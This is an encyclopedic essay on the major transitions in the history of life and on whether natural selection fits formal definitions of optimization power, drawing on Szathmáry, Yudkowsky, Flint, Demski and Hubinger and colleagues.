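# Evolution as an optimization process and the major transitions in the history of life

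## What are the major transitions in the history of life?

Major evolutionary transitions are the few changes in the history of life that created a new level of individual or a new way of storing and passing on information. For instance, single cells became parts of animals, and genes came to specify proteins through a code. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the idea its standard form in their 1995 book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, and *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995) presented it in a journal article. Some writers on intelligence have since treated natural selection as the first optimization process on Earth, a search through possible designs, and interpreted the transitions as changes in how strongly or how well it searches. Whether that interpretation holds depends on what natural selection is and on which events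 count as transitions, and biologists disagree about which events count.

### Natural selection and its terms

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how many descendants they leave. Three conditions are enough to make it possible. Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, states them in a form that goes back to the biologist Richard Lewontin. First, members of the population must differ in some trait. Second, differences in the trait must correlate with differences in fitness, which is the expected reproductive success of a variant in a given environment. Third, fitness must be heritable, so that the offspring of successful parents tend to succeed as well. These conditions do not refer to genes or bodies, and both molecules and insect colonies can meet them, so the same theory can cover the origin of the first cells and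 of the first insect colonies.

A replicator, in the sense that matters for evolution, is anything whose variations reappear in its copies. Fire does not qualify because it multiplies without heredity, an example from Maynard Smith that Szathmáry repeats in *The evolution of replicators* (2000). One fire starts another, but the colour and temperature of the new fire depend on its surroundings, not on whether a match or a burner lit it.

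An invented population of 1,000 single-celled organisms that reproduce by division can illustrate the other terms. Two of their genes each come in two versions, A or a and B or b. An organism's genotype is its combination of these versions, so there are four possible genotypes: ab, aB, Ab and AB. A mutation is a change in the genetic material, here a switch of one gene from one version to the other. Suppose that nearly all the cells are ab, and that an aB cell leaves on average 1.1 descendants for every one that an ab cell leaves. Once aB makes up a tenth of the population, the ratio of aB to ab grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation, and aB reaches half the population after about 23 generations.

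The first aB cell is less likely to succeed than this arithmetic suggests, because luck also affects how many descendants a cell leaves. If that number varies randomly around an average of 1.1 (as in a Poisson distribution), the cell has a one-in-three chance of leaving no descendants in the next generation, and a more than 80% chance that its line eventually dies out. Random genetic drift is change in the frequency of variants caused by this kind of luck. Drift matters more in small populations, where it can spread a harmful variant as well as eliminate a useful one.

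A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every genotype and treats genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours. In the example, suppose ab has fitness 1.0, aB 1.1, Ab 1.2 and AB 0.9. The landscape has two peaks, aB and Ab. Selection can take a population from ab to either peak, depending on which mutation arises and survives. If the population reaches aB, the higher peak is two mutations away, and both routes to it pass through a less fit genotype, either ab or AB, so selection tends to keep the population at aB. Real genomes have far more than two places that can change, and experiments are needed to find out how often their landscapes trap populations in this way.

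### The lists of 1995 and 2015

The original list had eight entries. Twenty years later, Szathmáry (2015) cut it to seven in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*. He made the origin of chromosomes a phase in the origin of protocells (the first simple cells), stopped listing sex as a separate entry, and added plastids, the photosynthetic organelles of plants and algae, which descend from free-living cells that other cells engulfed. The numbers in the table below show each event's place on each list. Eukaryotic cells, such as those of animals, plants and fungi, have a nucleus, which prokaryotes such as bacteria lack. The dates for cells and insect colonies come from Clarke, and the date for eukaryotes comes from Robin, Denton and colleagues (2021), *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information*. For several of the other events, biologists know the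 order better than the date.

| Event | 1995 list | 2015 list | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules gather in compartments (protocells) | 1 | 1 | about 3.5 billion years ago |
| Separate genes join into chromosomes | 2 | part of 1 | unknown, perhaps before DNA |
| Genetic code: DNA stores information, proteins do most of the chemical work | 3 | 2 | before the last common ancestor of living cells |
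| Eukaryotic cells | 4 | 3 | perhaps by 1.6 billion years ago |
| Sex | 5 | part of 3 | early in the history of eukaryotes |
| Plastids | absent | 4 | after the first eukaryotes |
| Multicellular animals, plants and fungi | 6 | 5 | several separate origins; large bodies from roughly 600 million years ago |
| Colonies with non-reproducing castes | 7 | 6 | about 150 million years ago in insects |
| Human societies with language | 8 | 7 | no agreed date |

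Clarke points out that at every transition in such a table, some descendants of the original units stayed as they were, and the simpler forms went on living beside the more complex ones. The table is therefore not a ladder that life as a whole has climbed. Several of the transitions also happened more than once. Clarke cites an estimate that at least 25 lineages became multicellular independently. Szathmáry claims an increase in complexity only for certain lineages, on a planet that can still be regarded as dominated by prokaryotes. He also allows that average complexity could rise without any drive towards it, because living things cannot be simpler than some minimum, and a random walk that starts near that minimum will on average move away from it.

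A major transition can take a long time to change the world. Robin and colleagues note that eukaryotes remained a minor part of bacteria-dominated ecosystems for about a billion years before large multicellular forms spread. They also complain that lists of major transitions leave out photosynthesis, which altered whole ecosystems but created neither a new level of individual nor a new means of inheritance.

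### New individuals and new kinds of inheritance

In his review of the 1995 book, the biologist David Queller described it as two books in one, which he titled "The Acquisition of Inheritance Characteristics" and "Cooperators since Life Began". Szathmáry agrees but defends combining them. A unit of evolution must multiply and pass on variations, so a change in what multiplies and a change in how variations are passed on both change the conditions under which selection works. He sees no reason to expect either kind of change alone to cover every major transition.

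One of Queller's imaginary books is about cooperation. It covers transitions in individuality, in which units that once reproduced alone become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Mitochondria, which supply eukaryotic cells with energy, descend from free-living ancestors but can now replicate only inside those cells. Clarke defines these transitions more precisely. Before a transition, heritable differences in fitness exist among separate objects, such as solitary amoebae. Afterward, they exist only among aggregates of those objects, and the parts no longer compete with each other inside the whole. She considers a polar bear roughly an example of a completed transition, but adds that real organisms almost never reach this ideal because some conflict among their parts remains. By this standard, a mere clump of cells has not made a transition. The evolution of flight was not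 a transition either, because it did not combine birds into anything larger.

The other subject is how information is inherited. When the genetic code arose, sequences of nucleic acid came to stand for sequences of protein. Multicellular bodies depend on epigenetic inheritance, in which a dividing cell passes on its pattern of gene activity along with its genes, so that liver cells produce liver cells. Human language lets people pass on what they have learned. Szathmáry's table has an entry under both headings for each of the seven events. Some of these pairings are easier to accept than others. For plastids, the new form of information storage is a genome made up of compartments that work together, which is a much less dramatic change than the genetic code.

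Queller distinguishes two kinds of transitions in individuality. In a fraternal transition the units that join are alike, as when the daughters of one cell stay together and form a body. The first benefits come from size, and division of labour follows later. Some members can give up reproduction altogether, because the relatives they help carry the same genes. In an egalitarian transition the units are unlike, as when an archaeon (a prokaryote from a group distinct from bacteria) and a bacterium combined to form the eukaryotic cell. The partners bring different abilities from the start. Neither can rely on the other to pass on its genes, so both must keep reproducing. According to Szathmáry, the main control on conflict is kinship in fraternal transitions and fairness in reproduction in egalitarian ones.

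### Limited and unlimited heredity

How much a new inheritance system can achieve depends on how many different things it can pass on. Heredity is limited if the possible types are fewer than the individuals in the population, or about as many. It is unlimited if the types far outnumber the individuals. In his paper of 2000 Szathmáry shows with two formulas how large the difference can be. Consider a replicator made of *k* building blocks, of which there are *n* kinds. If it copies the exact order of the blocks, as DNA does, the number of possible types is

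*n*<sup>*k*</sup>.

If only the overall composition passes on, as in a hypothetical droplet of fatty molecules that grows and splits, the number is at most

(*n* + *k* − 1)! / ((*n* − 1)! *k*!).

With four kinds of block and a length of 100, the first formula gives about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> types and the second gives 176,851. Even the smaller figure is an overestimate, because many of the compositions would not be stable enough to persist.

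Copying in order does not guarantee unlimited heredity, though. Chemists have made short nucleic acids that replicate without enzymes, but Szathmáry still classes these as limited because they have to be short for the two strands to separate. The distinction also depends on population size, as *A New Replicator*, a theoretical paper on replication, emphasises. A chain of ten blocks of four kinds has about a million possible types, which is many for a population of a thousand but few for a population of a billion. Genomes easily meet the stricter requirement Szathmáry set in 2015, that the possible types vastly exceed the number of individuals across the whole history of life.

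The amount of possible variation also depends on the level at which one counts it. One inheritance system is the self-sustaining loop, in which a gene's product keeps that gene switched on. In a table reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inheritance Systems*, the biologists Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb rate the variation as limited for a single loop but unlimited for a cell. If each loop is either on or off, a cell with twenty independent loops has more than a million possible states.

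Szathmáry describes evolution as typically moving from limited to unlimited heredity, and he finds this pattern in genes, epigenetic inheritance and language. Unlimited heredity matters because it allows cumulative change. A lineage with only a few heritable states soon runs through all of them, and selection can then only change their proportions. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* states that heritable variants must far outnumber the challenges a lineage is likely to face if traits are to last and improvements are to build on one another. Unlimited heredity is the idea in transition theory that comes closest to the vocabulary of search, but it concerns how many designs are within reach, not how well or how fast selection finds the good ones.

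### Replicators, sex and brains

The two lists omit some milestones that one might expect in a history of ever better search, such as the origin of the first hereditary replicators. Szathmáry calls this origin an unsolved problem and says it was not itself an evolutionary transition, because Darwinian evolution is impossible until hereditary replicators exist. He does allow for a grey zone in which chemistry and evolution overlapped, with networks of molecules that promoted one another's formation. Still, the appearance of replicators started natural selection, so it cannot have been an improvement in it.

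Sex was on the 1995 list of major transitions but has no entry of its own on the 2015 list. Szathmáry now treats it as part of how the eukaryotic cell arose and held together, beginning with a cycle in which cells fused and split again. This change in classification leaves open how much sex contributes to adaptation, so sex can matter a great deal to a theory of evolutionary search without counting as a major transition.

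Neither list includes brains, though human language is listed as a property of societies. In *Evolution of information in major transitions*, Jablonka and Lamb (2005) disagree with Maynard Smith and Szathmáry and count the nervous system as a major transition. Using both of Queller's themes, they argue that nerves changed how cells exchange information and profoundly altered the individuals that had them, and that nerves led to a new type of heredity, in which animals pass on learned behaviour. Robin and colleagues instead class larger brains with flight, as an adaptation that brings a great competitive advantage and can prepare the way for a transition such as language.

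### What belongs on the list

One biologist can add brains to the list and another can remove sex, and critics have long argued that nothing unites the transitions on the list. Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, quotes two of these critics, Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson, who called the framework "philosophically muddled and scientifically casual", and he agrees that it needs repair. He compares eight versions of the framework, including his own. All eight include eukaryotic cells, multicellularity and insect-style societies, but only three include sex, three include language, and two include the genetic code.

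The usual remedy is to keep the new kinds of individual and drop the new information systems. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, leave out the genetic code, sex and language, and set two tests for the remaining transitions. The members of a group must have become unable to replicate outside it, and they must have so little conflict that the group can be treated as an individual. Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants pass both tests. Slime moulds, whose cells live alone for many generations and gather only when conditions are harsh, fail both. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can breed without the soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies but have too much conflict within them. Humans, the last entry on both of the older lists, fail both tests.

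Herron's criterion is close to this one. He argues that a major transition is an evolutionary change that produces a new population of evolutionary individuals, meaning units on which selection can act. He compares redefining the term this way to astronomers' redefinition of "planet" to exclude Pluto. In his view, a category is useful when what one learns about some members is likely to hold for the rest. His criterion would exclude the genetic code and language but add neglected cases that meet it, giving biologists a larger sample to generalise from. West and colleagues look for groups that have passed both tests, while Herron also wants to study partial and doubtful cases. Individuality comes in degrees, and he concedes that any cutoff will be arbitrary.

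Szathmáry answers the charge of disunity by saying that nobody ever claimed that all the transitions shared all the features. This is true, but it means we can no longer expect a finding about one transition to carry over to the next. Usage has been moving toward a narrower, more uniform list. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) uses "major evolutionary transitions in individuality" for events that alter the units of evolution themselves. The narrower list is clearly better for explaining how cooperation survives cheating, since it compares like with like. But it has a serious drawback for judging evolution as a search, because it leaves out the genetic code, sex and language, which are among the events most likely to have changed how the search works. The longer lists keep more of those candidates, but they mix changes in the method of search with changes in what selection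 acts on.

The claim examined here is that these events increased optimization power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, measures this power by the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one a process reaches, with a smaller share meaning more power. Biologists make a similar claim when they say, as *Transitions in cognitive evolution* does, that the transitions changed what later lineages could evolve. But the paper adds that mundane pressures such as efficiency and stability could have driven the transitions. A transition could therefore have spread for reasons unrelated to better search, and it may have strengthened selection on one unit while weakening it on another.

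## What is optimization power, and does evolution fit the definitions?

A claim that some transition made evolution a stronger search needs a measure of strength. Yudkowsky proposed one in two blog posts, *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), and meant it to cover natural selection as well as minds. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains on the order of 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Nearly every other arrangement of those atoms would be worse than a Corolla, and most would not be vehicles, so by his measure producing the car took a great deal of optimization.

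### Yudkowsky's measure

Suppose that a process produces an outcome *x*, and that a preference ordering ranks all the outcomes that could have occurred. Optimization power is then

OP(*x*) = −log<sub>2</sub> (number of outcomes ranked at least as high as *x* / number of all outcomes).

If some outcomes are more likely than others to arise without any optimization, probabilities replace the counts:

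OP(*x*) = −log<sub>2</sub> (total baseline probability of the outcomes ranked at least as high as *x*).

The baseline is the distribution of outcomes expected without optimization, and the result is in bits. An outcome in the top half of that distribution scores at least one bit, and one that chance would match once in a million tries scores about 20.

One example is random strings of 100 binary digits, ranked by how many ones they contain. There are 2<sup>100</sup> such strings, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and about 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> of them have at least 90 ones. That share is about 1.5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, so a process that reaches 90 ones has exerted about 56 bits of optimization power.

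| Ones reached | Optimization power in bits |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 5.1 |
| 70 | 14.6 |
| 80 | 30.7 |
| 90 | 55.9 |
| 100 | 100 |

An improvement of the same size adds more bits when it starts from a higher score. Going from 50 ones to 60 adds about 4 bits, while going from 90 to 100 adds 44.

The same arithmetic works for the invented population described earlier, whose four genotypes rank Ab, aB, ab and AB from fittest to least fit. If all four are treated as equally likely, a population at ab scores 0.4 bits, because three of the four genotypes are at least as fit. A population at the lower peak, aB, scores 1 bit, and one at the higher peak, Ab, scores 2 bits.

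Three inputs go into every such calculation: a space of outcomes, a baseline distribution and an ordering. The coin-toss example supplies all three. For evolution, somebody has to choose them. (Biochemists have a close relative of this measure, functional information, which ranks molecules by how well they do a stated job and so has an easier time with the ordering.)

### Ranking by fitness

A ranking used to measure optimization power has to stay the same while a process climbs it, but rankings by fitness, the seemingly natural choice for evolution, often change. If a mutation protects a bacterium from an antibiotic but slows its growth, the bacterium may rank at the top while the drug is present and near the bottom once the drug is gone. A population of these bacteria would then lose bits of optimization power even though no genome had changed. A biologist can avoid this by specifying the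 environment in advance. Competitors are harder to hold fixed, because the evolving population is itself a large part of each member's environment.

Yudkowsky acknowledges one such case in *Optimization*. Variant A may outcompete B, B outcompete C, and C outcompete A. A population of C then gives way to B, then to A, then to C again. Each replacement is natural selection in the ordinary sense, but after three of them the population is back where it began, so no fixed ranking can count all three as improvements. Yudkowsky concludes that one cannot interpret a system in such a cycle as performing optimization. So even on his own account, selection can continue indefinitely without optimization.

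A commenter on the post replied that a cycle may serve a purpose. If a jailer offers food, water or a good book every few hours, a sensible prisoner will not pick the same one each time, because each choice changes what is worth having next. Biology has a partial equivalent. When a variant does well only while it is rare, selection can move the population to a stable mixture of variants, and one can rank whole populations by how close they are to that mixture. This restores an ordering, but the ordering reflects only where the population tends to go. A population that ranks high need not consist of organisms that survive or reproduce any better. Theorems on whether mean fitness must rise bear on how often a population moves up this ranking without such an improvement.

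Another danger is choosing the ordering after the fact. One can then declare whatever a system does to have been its target, which would make everything a powerful optimizer. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that describing a system by its goal shorten the description of what it will do, even when the statement of the goal is counted in the length. For example, it was far easier to predict that the chess computer Deep Blue would win than to predict its moves. Evolution sometimes passes this test. Someone who exposes many flasks of bacteria to a slowly rising dose of an antibiotic can often predict resistance without knowing which mutations will provide it. No comparable prediction was available for the history of life, because "high fitness in its own environment" describes an oak tree and the bacteria on its leaves equally well.

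### What would have happened without selection

The baseline is even more of a problem. For example, a bacterium might have a genome of 4.6 million bases, in which one particular change to a single base gives resistance to a drug. If one cell in a hundred already carries that change when the drug arrives and kills all the others, the amount of optimization that has occurred depends on the baseline used to measure it.

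- Compared with picking a cell at random from the population before treatment, the outcome is worth 6.6 bits.
- Compared with a random single-base mutant of the original genome, of which there are 13.8 million, it is worth about 24 bits.
- Compared with a random sequence of the same length, it could be worth anything up to 9.2 million bits. The true figure depends on how many other sequences would do as well, and nobody knows that number.

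All of these baselines are defensible. The first isolates the effect of the killing, the second adds the search for the mutation, and the last counts selection over the bacterium's entire ancestry. A statement that evolution exerted a certain number of bits of optimization power therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the baseline.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later attempt to make the idea more rigorous, includes the baseline explicitly in its formula. One commenter objected that working out the baseline distribution "is the entire problem, basically". Getting a taco takes little effort in Berkeley and a great deal in a desert, so a score can reflect a person's surroundings as much as their ability. Another commenter objected that under any measure built on expectations, a process looks less optimized the better one understands it. Alex Altair, who has drafted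 his own introduction to optimization, answered that the baseline should describe what one would expect if there were no optimizer. Knowing how the optimizer works then doesn't change the score.

Altair's answer works fairly well for evolution over short periods, because population geneticists already have a standard model without selection, in which mutation and drift continue but every variant has the same expected number of descendants. Over a billion years, however, this baseline describes a world that could not exist. If sequences that cannot build a living cell left as many descendants as those that can, genomes would decay into near-random strings, and no organisms would remain to reproduce.

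A major transition may also change the baseline. Suppose that a new system of inheritance makes useful variants a thousand times more common among random mutants. Selection that reaches the same outcome as before would then score about 10 bits lower, because chance alone would reach that outcome more often. The innovation would appear to have weakened evolution even though it helped. It would count as a gain against the old baseline, but only through any better outcomes that followed. A claim that a transition raised optimization power therefore needs to specify which baseline it uses.

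### Trials and resources

The measure doesn't count how much searching was needed to reach the result. Generating random strings until one contains at least 90 ones takes about 6.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> strings on average. A simple climbing procedure starts from a string with 50 ones, switches one randomly chosen digit at a time, and keeps the switch only if the number of ones rises. On average, it tries about 157 switches to reach 90 ones. Both results score the same 56 bits. As a commenter on *Optimization* pointed out, a measure that ignores the amount of searching usually favours exhaustive search.

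Yudkowsky also uses the gap between these two numbers to answer an old creationist argument, that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. That is true of shaking. In evolution, mutations also arise by chance, but selection keeps some of them for reasons other than chance, and the improvements accumulate.

Because optimization power leaves out the resources used, Yudkowsky divides it by them and calls the result efficiency. He defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. In the example, the climbing procedure gains about 0.35 bits per switch, while blind guessing gains less than 10<sup>−15</sup> bits per string. Yudkowsky therefore calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though nobody can yet build a butterfly. He argues that human engineers use vastly less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species.

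He gives no figures for either side, and it is not obvious what to count. A flask with a billion bacteria tests a great many mutants in each generation, so it looks fast per generation but wasteful per cell. It is equally unclear what to count for human engineering. Another commenter noted that what a car builder can achieve depends on what the surrounding society has already discovered. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and said this was one reason he spoke of optimization processes rather than optimizers. But then the resources that went into the economy and the science belong in the denominator too. Evolution's efficiency is plausibly low, but nobody has measured it so far.

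Dividing by resources has another weakness, which affects any comparison between periods. The climbing procedure needs about 157 switches to gain 55 bits as it goes from 50 ones to 90, then about 293 more to gain the last 44 bits. Its efficiency falls from 0.35 to 0.15 bits per switch, although its rule has not changed. Similarly, a change in the pace of adaptation need not mean that evolution has become better or worse at searching, because the remaining improvements may have become harder or easier to find.

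Depending on the shape of the landscape, processes of different ability can also get the same score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared a process that can only climb the nearest hill with one that can find the highest peak in a range. If both end at equally rare heights, they score the same, though the second seems more capable. Yudkowsky replied that he was deliberately not describing the structure of the space, because that structure depends on the searcher: the designs that are close together for a human engineer are not the ones that are close together for mutating DNA. This is reasonable for a measure of results, but the 1 bit scored by a population stuck at aB doesn't show that the population is stuck.

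### Sizes of differences, and differences between states

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of the outcomes, so a huge improvement and a tiny one count the same if they move past the same number of other outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version based on a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. One candidate replaces the share of probability with the share of expected utility, with utility measured from the worst possible outcome. Adding an even worse outcome then changes every score, even if that outcome has zero probability.

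That is a serious defect for most utility functions, since their zero point is arbitrary. But fitness has a natural minimum, because no organism can leave fewer than zero descendants. With zero as the worst case for the four genotypes, aB scores 0.87 bits instead of 1, and Ab scores 1.81 instead of 2.

Altair thinks optimization needs no such numbers. On his view, an agent needs a utility function to choose between gambles, whereas natural selection just generates mutations, some of which die out. But an ordering of outcomes alone can rank variants wrongly, as an invented example shows. Suppose an organism leaves 0, 3 or 4 surviving offspring, each equally likely under the baseline. A variant that always leaves 3 scores 0.58 bits. A variant that leaves 0 or 4 with equal chance averages 0.79 bits, although it leaves only 2 offspring on average and will lose to the first in a large population.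 Ranking the variants themselves by fitness, as Altair presumably would, restores the right order. But fitness is itself an average over gambles, so calculating it requires the offspring numbers that the ordering was supposed to make unnecessary.

Mathematics also limits what a measure based on utility could add. Six conditions seem natural for such a measure. It should vary continuously, and it should not depend on the unit or the zero point of the utility scale. It should be zero when expected utility is at its baseline value, and higher whenever expected utility is higher. The score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its parts. Any measure that meets all six conditions is expected utility, shifted so that the baseline is zero and expressed in some chosen unit. With fitness in place of utility, the measure would be the gain in mean fitness, which population geneticists could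 calculate without any theory of optimization. One way to avoid this result is to drop the averaging condition and measure the smallest change to the baseline distribution that would have raised expected utility by as much, so that changes without benefit score zero.

Altair's own approach separates the definition of optimization from its measure. He says optimization occurs when the state of a system moves up an ordering, and Yudkowsky's formula measures how much has occurred. The optimization between two states is the difference between their scores, so going from 50 ones to 90, for example, is 55 bits of optimization. This helps with evolution because one can compare an ancestor with its descendant without knowing how rare life is among all arrangements of matter. Adding lifeless arrangements to the outcome space raises both scores by the same amount, provided that both rank above all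 the additions, so the difference stays the same.

However, a population at the top of a fitness peak scores zero from one generation to the next, even if selection is constantly removing harmful mutations that would otherwise lower its fitness. Measuring this effect requires comparing the actual population with the one that mutation alone would have produced, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline.

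### Bottle caps and livers

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected that definitions based on improbable outcomes would count a bottle cap as an optimizer. The cap keeps water in the bottle, and the arrangements with all the water inside are a tiny fraction of those possible if the molecules could be anywhere. Suppose each molecule in half a litre of water would be inside the bottle one time in 100,000 if it could move freely around a room. The cap would then score about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> bits, whereas a human genome can hold at most about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup>, at two bits for each of its roughly three billion bases.

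Yudkowsky's predictive test offers a reply. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he notes that if a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by saying that it wants to. Calling a cap an optimizer likewise adds nothing, because the cap is easy to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. This reply doesn't work for Filan's second example, the liver. A liver is very hard to describe mechanically, but it surely doesn't optimize its owner's bank balance, even though a person whose liver failed would soon stop earning money.

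This puzzle also arises in biology, because evolving systems have many parts without which nothing would adapt. Natural selection depends on the enzymes that copy DNA, for example, but those enzymes do not search for better designs. Locating the optimization requires a definition based on more than the final outcome, and the rival definitions differ mainly in what else they take into account.

### Return after a disturbance

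In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction. It must still tend towards the target set if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Colliding billiard balls do not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap also fails, because its target set is no smaller than its basin and spilled water does not return to the bottle.

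Flint also declines to divide every system into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A tree grows towards its full size even after someone cuts off a branch, but no part of the tree optimizes the rest. Similarly, he considers the liver a necessary part of a larger optimizing system, and he compares asking whether it is the optimizer to asking which part of a planet-and-star system does the orbiting.

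His only detailed biological case is that single tree, and he points out that natural selection may explain how the tree came to exist but does not drive its growth. But his definition applies quite easily to a population on a fixed landscape. In the example with four genotypes, selection leads from any of them to one of the two peaks, aB or Ab. If an experimenter switches one gene in every member of a population at a peak, mutation and selection will tend to return the population to that peak or move it to the other. The basin has four members and the target set has two, so this is a very weak optimizing system, but a real landscape could have a vast basin and relatively few peaks.

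Life as a whole is a more doubtful case. Flint describes life on Earth as an optimizing system that a large enough catastrophe could push out of its basin, but its target is unclear. If the target is any planet with life on it, the system is already there and only has to stay, like the water in the bottle. A planet with abundant life is a better candidate, since a few surviving cells could repopulate an empty ocean. Life would then be a robust optimizing system for abundance, but not for eyes, trees or intelligence unless these reliably reappeared after a disturbance had removed them.

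A critical reviewer writes below the essay that Flint has rediscovered the attractor, a standard concept in the mathematics of changing systems, and that his condition about disturbances adds nothing. On this definition, runaway global warming would optimize for heat. The reviewer wants to add learning, meaning that an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Evolution meets something like this requirement better than a ball does, since the same process of mutation and selection has adapted organisms to hot springs, deserts and other animals' intestines. In the comments on *Optimization*, Yudkowsky similarly says that working across domains is part of what distinguishes natural selection and human intelligence from narrow AI programs and other animals.

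The objection that Flint's definition is too broad still holds, because the definition also covers stars and rivers. If something compresses an ordinary star, the core heats up, fusion speeds up, and the extra pressure pushes the star back towards its former size. Rain that falls anywhere in a river's catchment tends to reach the same mouth, and if a landslide blocks the channel, the water pools until it can flow round the blockage. Flint would probably accept that both are optimizing systems, because he treats optimization as a matter of degree and calls the ball in its valley a weak case.

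### Trying options or steering along one path

Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try any option in its search space and get direct feedback on how good that option is. Trying one option does not change how good the others are, and only the final choice matters. A typical example is a program that tests millions of settings and reports the best one. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path. It gets no feedback on the options it did not choose, and each choice affects later ones.

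Selection and control processes raise different measurement problems. In a selection process, the possibilities can be inspected, so one can compare the result with a randomly chosen possibility. In a control process, such as steering a guided missile, the alternatives never happened, so the baseline depends on someone's judgement about what the missile could have done and what an unguided missile would have done.

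Demski calls evolution "obviously a selection process", but admits that it behaves more like an online algorithm, which has to perform acceptably throughout. Evolution fits the definition more loosely than "obviously" implies. Selection tries out real variants and keeps some of them, but drift makes the feedback noisy. Most of the search space is out of reach at any time, because new variants have to be close to existing organisms. When a variant spreads, it changes the fitness of later ones. There is also no final output, because every generation has to live.

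Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a process more than two classes of object. This idea is useful for studying evolution because it separates what biologists can measure from what they can't. Within a single generation, variants compete side by side, and a biologist can compare the parents of the next generation with a random sample of the population. Over a billion years, however, a lineage has followed only one path. Its optimization power over that time depends on histories that never took place, and data about the actual history can't supply them.

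### Search with a written objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the strictest definition. Under it, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, regardless of the results it produces. A bottle cap therefore does not optimize anything, although its designer did by searching through possible tools for holding water in a bottle.

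Natural selection meets the first half of this definition at best. Variants arise and some of them spread, which is a kind of search. But no gene, organism, or environment contains a function that scores genotypes. A bacterium's fitness depends on how many descendants it can be expected to leave, and selection can occur without anything calculating that number. A computer program that mutates strings and keeps those with more ones does meet the definition, because its code contains the rule for counting ones. This difference holds even if the two processes go through the same steps in the same order.

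Hubinger and colleagues have good reason to define optimizers strictly, because they want to know when a trained neural network has itself become an optimizer, with an objective that might differ from the one used to train it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the process that trained it the base optimizer. Calling evolution the base optimizer and the brains it produced mesa-optimizers stretches the definition to include evolution. Demski objects that the definition also leaves out systems that steer effectively without any search. Plants, for example, achieve complicated goals in complicated environments, although they don't appear to contain a representation of any target.

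### Which definitions admit natural selection

The research group Dovetail acknowledges in its wiki page *Defining optimization* (March 2026 version) that no formal definition is generally accepted, although people tend to feel that they know optimization when they see it. Dovetail counts simple attractors as optimizers but considers them dull, and finds the interesting cases in the narrower class of agents.

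Demski's selection process is the most defensible definition to use for evolution, when applied to variants that compete in the same population at the same time. It identifies the trial and retention of variants, which distinguish natural selection from a river, and it does not require anyone to specify a goal. But it is too narrow to support the claim that optimization power rose across the history of life. That claim needs an ordering of outcomes and a baseline that remain valid from one transition to the next.

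| Definition | Natural selection | A star or a river |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: an outcome that ranks higher than chance would be likely to reach | Yes, given a fixed environment and a stated baseline, and if variants do not beat one another in a cycle | Can score many bits, but fails the predictive test because simple physics describes it as well |
| Altair: a state that moves up an ordering | Yes while a population is adapting; no net gain once it stays at a peak | Yes, for example if water ranks higher the lower it lies |
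| Flint: a small target set, reached from a wider basin despite disturbances | Yes for a population on a fixed landscape; for life as a whole, only with a target such as abundance | Yes |
| Demski, selection: trying options and keeping the better ones | Yes for variants that compete in one generation, though with noisy feedback and few options within reach | No |
| Demski, control: steering along a single path | Arguably, for a lineage over its whole history | No, since neither has anything like sensors and actuators |
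| Hubinger and colleagues: internal search with an explicit objective | No in nature; yes in a computer simulation with a written fitness function | No |

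## How is the history of life retold as a history of optimization, and do the dates support it?

In 2008 Yudkowsky applied his idea of optimization to the history of life in blog posts debating the future of artificial intelligence with the economist Robin Hanson. On his account, cumulative search began with the first replicators. Natural selection then searched by rules that rarely changed, and the few changes divide life's history into epochs. Hanson took this as a claim about growth rates and checked it against the fossil record.

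### Search before and after the first replicator

Before there were replicators, things were common only if they formed easily or lasted a long time. A star that burned unusually long passed nothing on to the next star, so each new star was a new draw from roughly the same distribution. Yudkowsky calls this blind search. He adds that the draws were not wholly independent, because stars made planets more likely and planets made pools of organic chemicals more likely. But no process tested variations on what had already succeeded.

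Yudkowsky imagines a replicator that had a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of forming and then made ten billion copies of itself, so that its pattern became ten billion times easier to come across. He thinks the copying errors mattered far more than the copying itself. Some faulty copies replicated better than the original and became common, so later errors produced variations on an improved design. A mountain on the early Earth would have outweighed all these molecules, but he thinks the mass of life matters only because it carries out the search.

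*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, one of the 2008 posts, distinguishes two levels in evolution. The object level is what selection optimizes, such as a cat or a wing. The meta level is the process that does the optimizing, which in sexual organisms consists of mutation, recombination and selection. A cat is far more complicated than that process. A mutation that sharpens a cat's eyesight may make further improvements in cats possible, but it doesn't change the process. Yudkowsky therefore describes the meta level as almost entirely protected from changes at the object level. He compares evolution to a search that jumps from island to island, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs". Good islands tend to have better ones next to them, so improvements can come faster and faster even though the optimization pressure stays constant.

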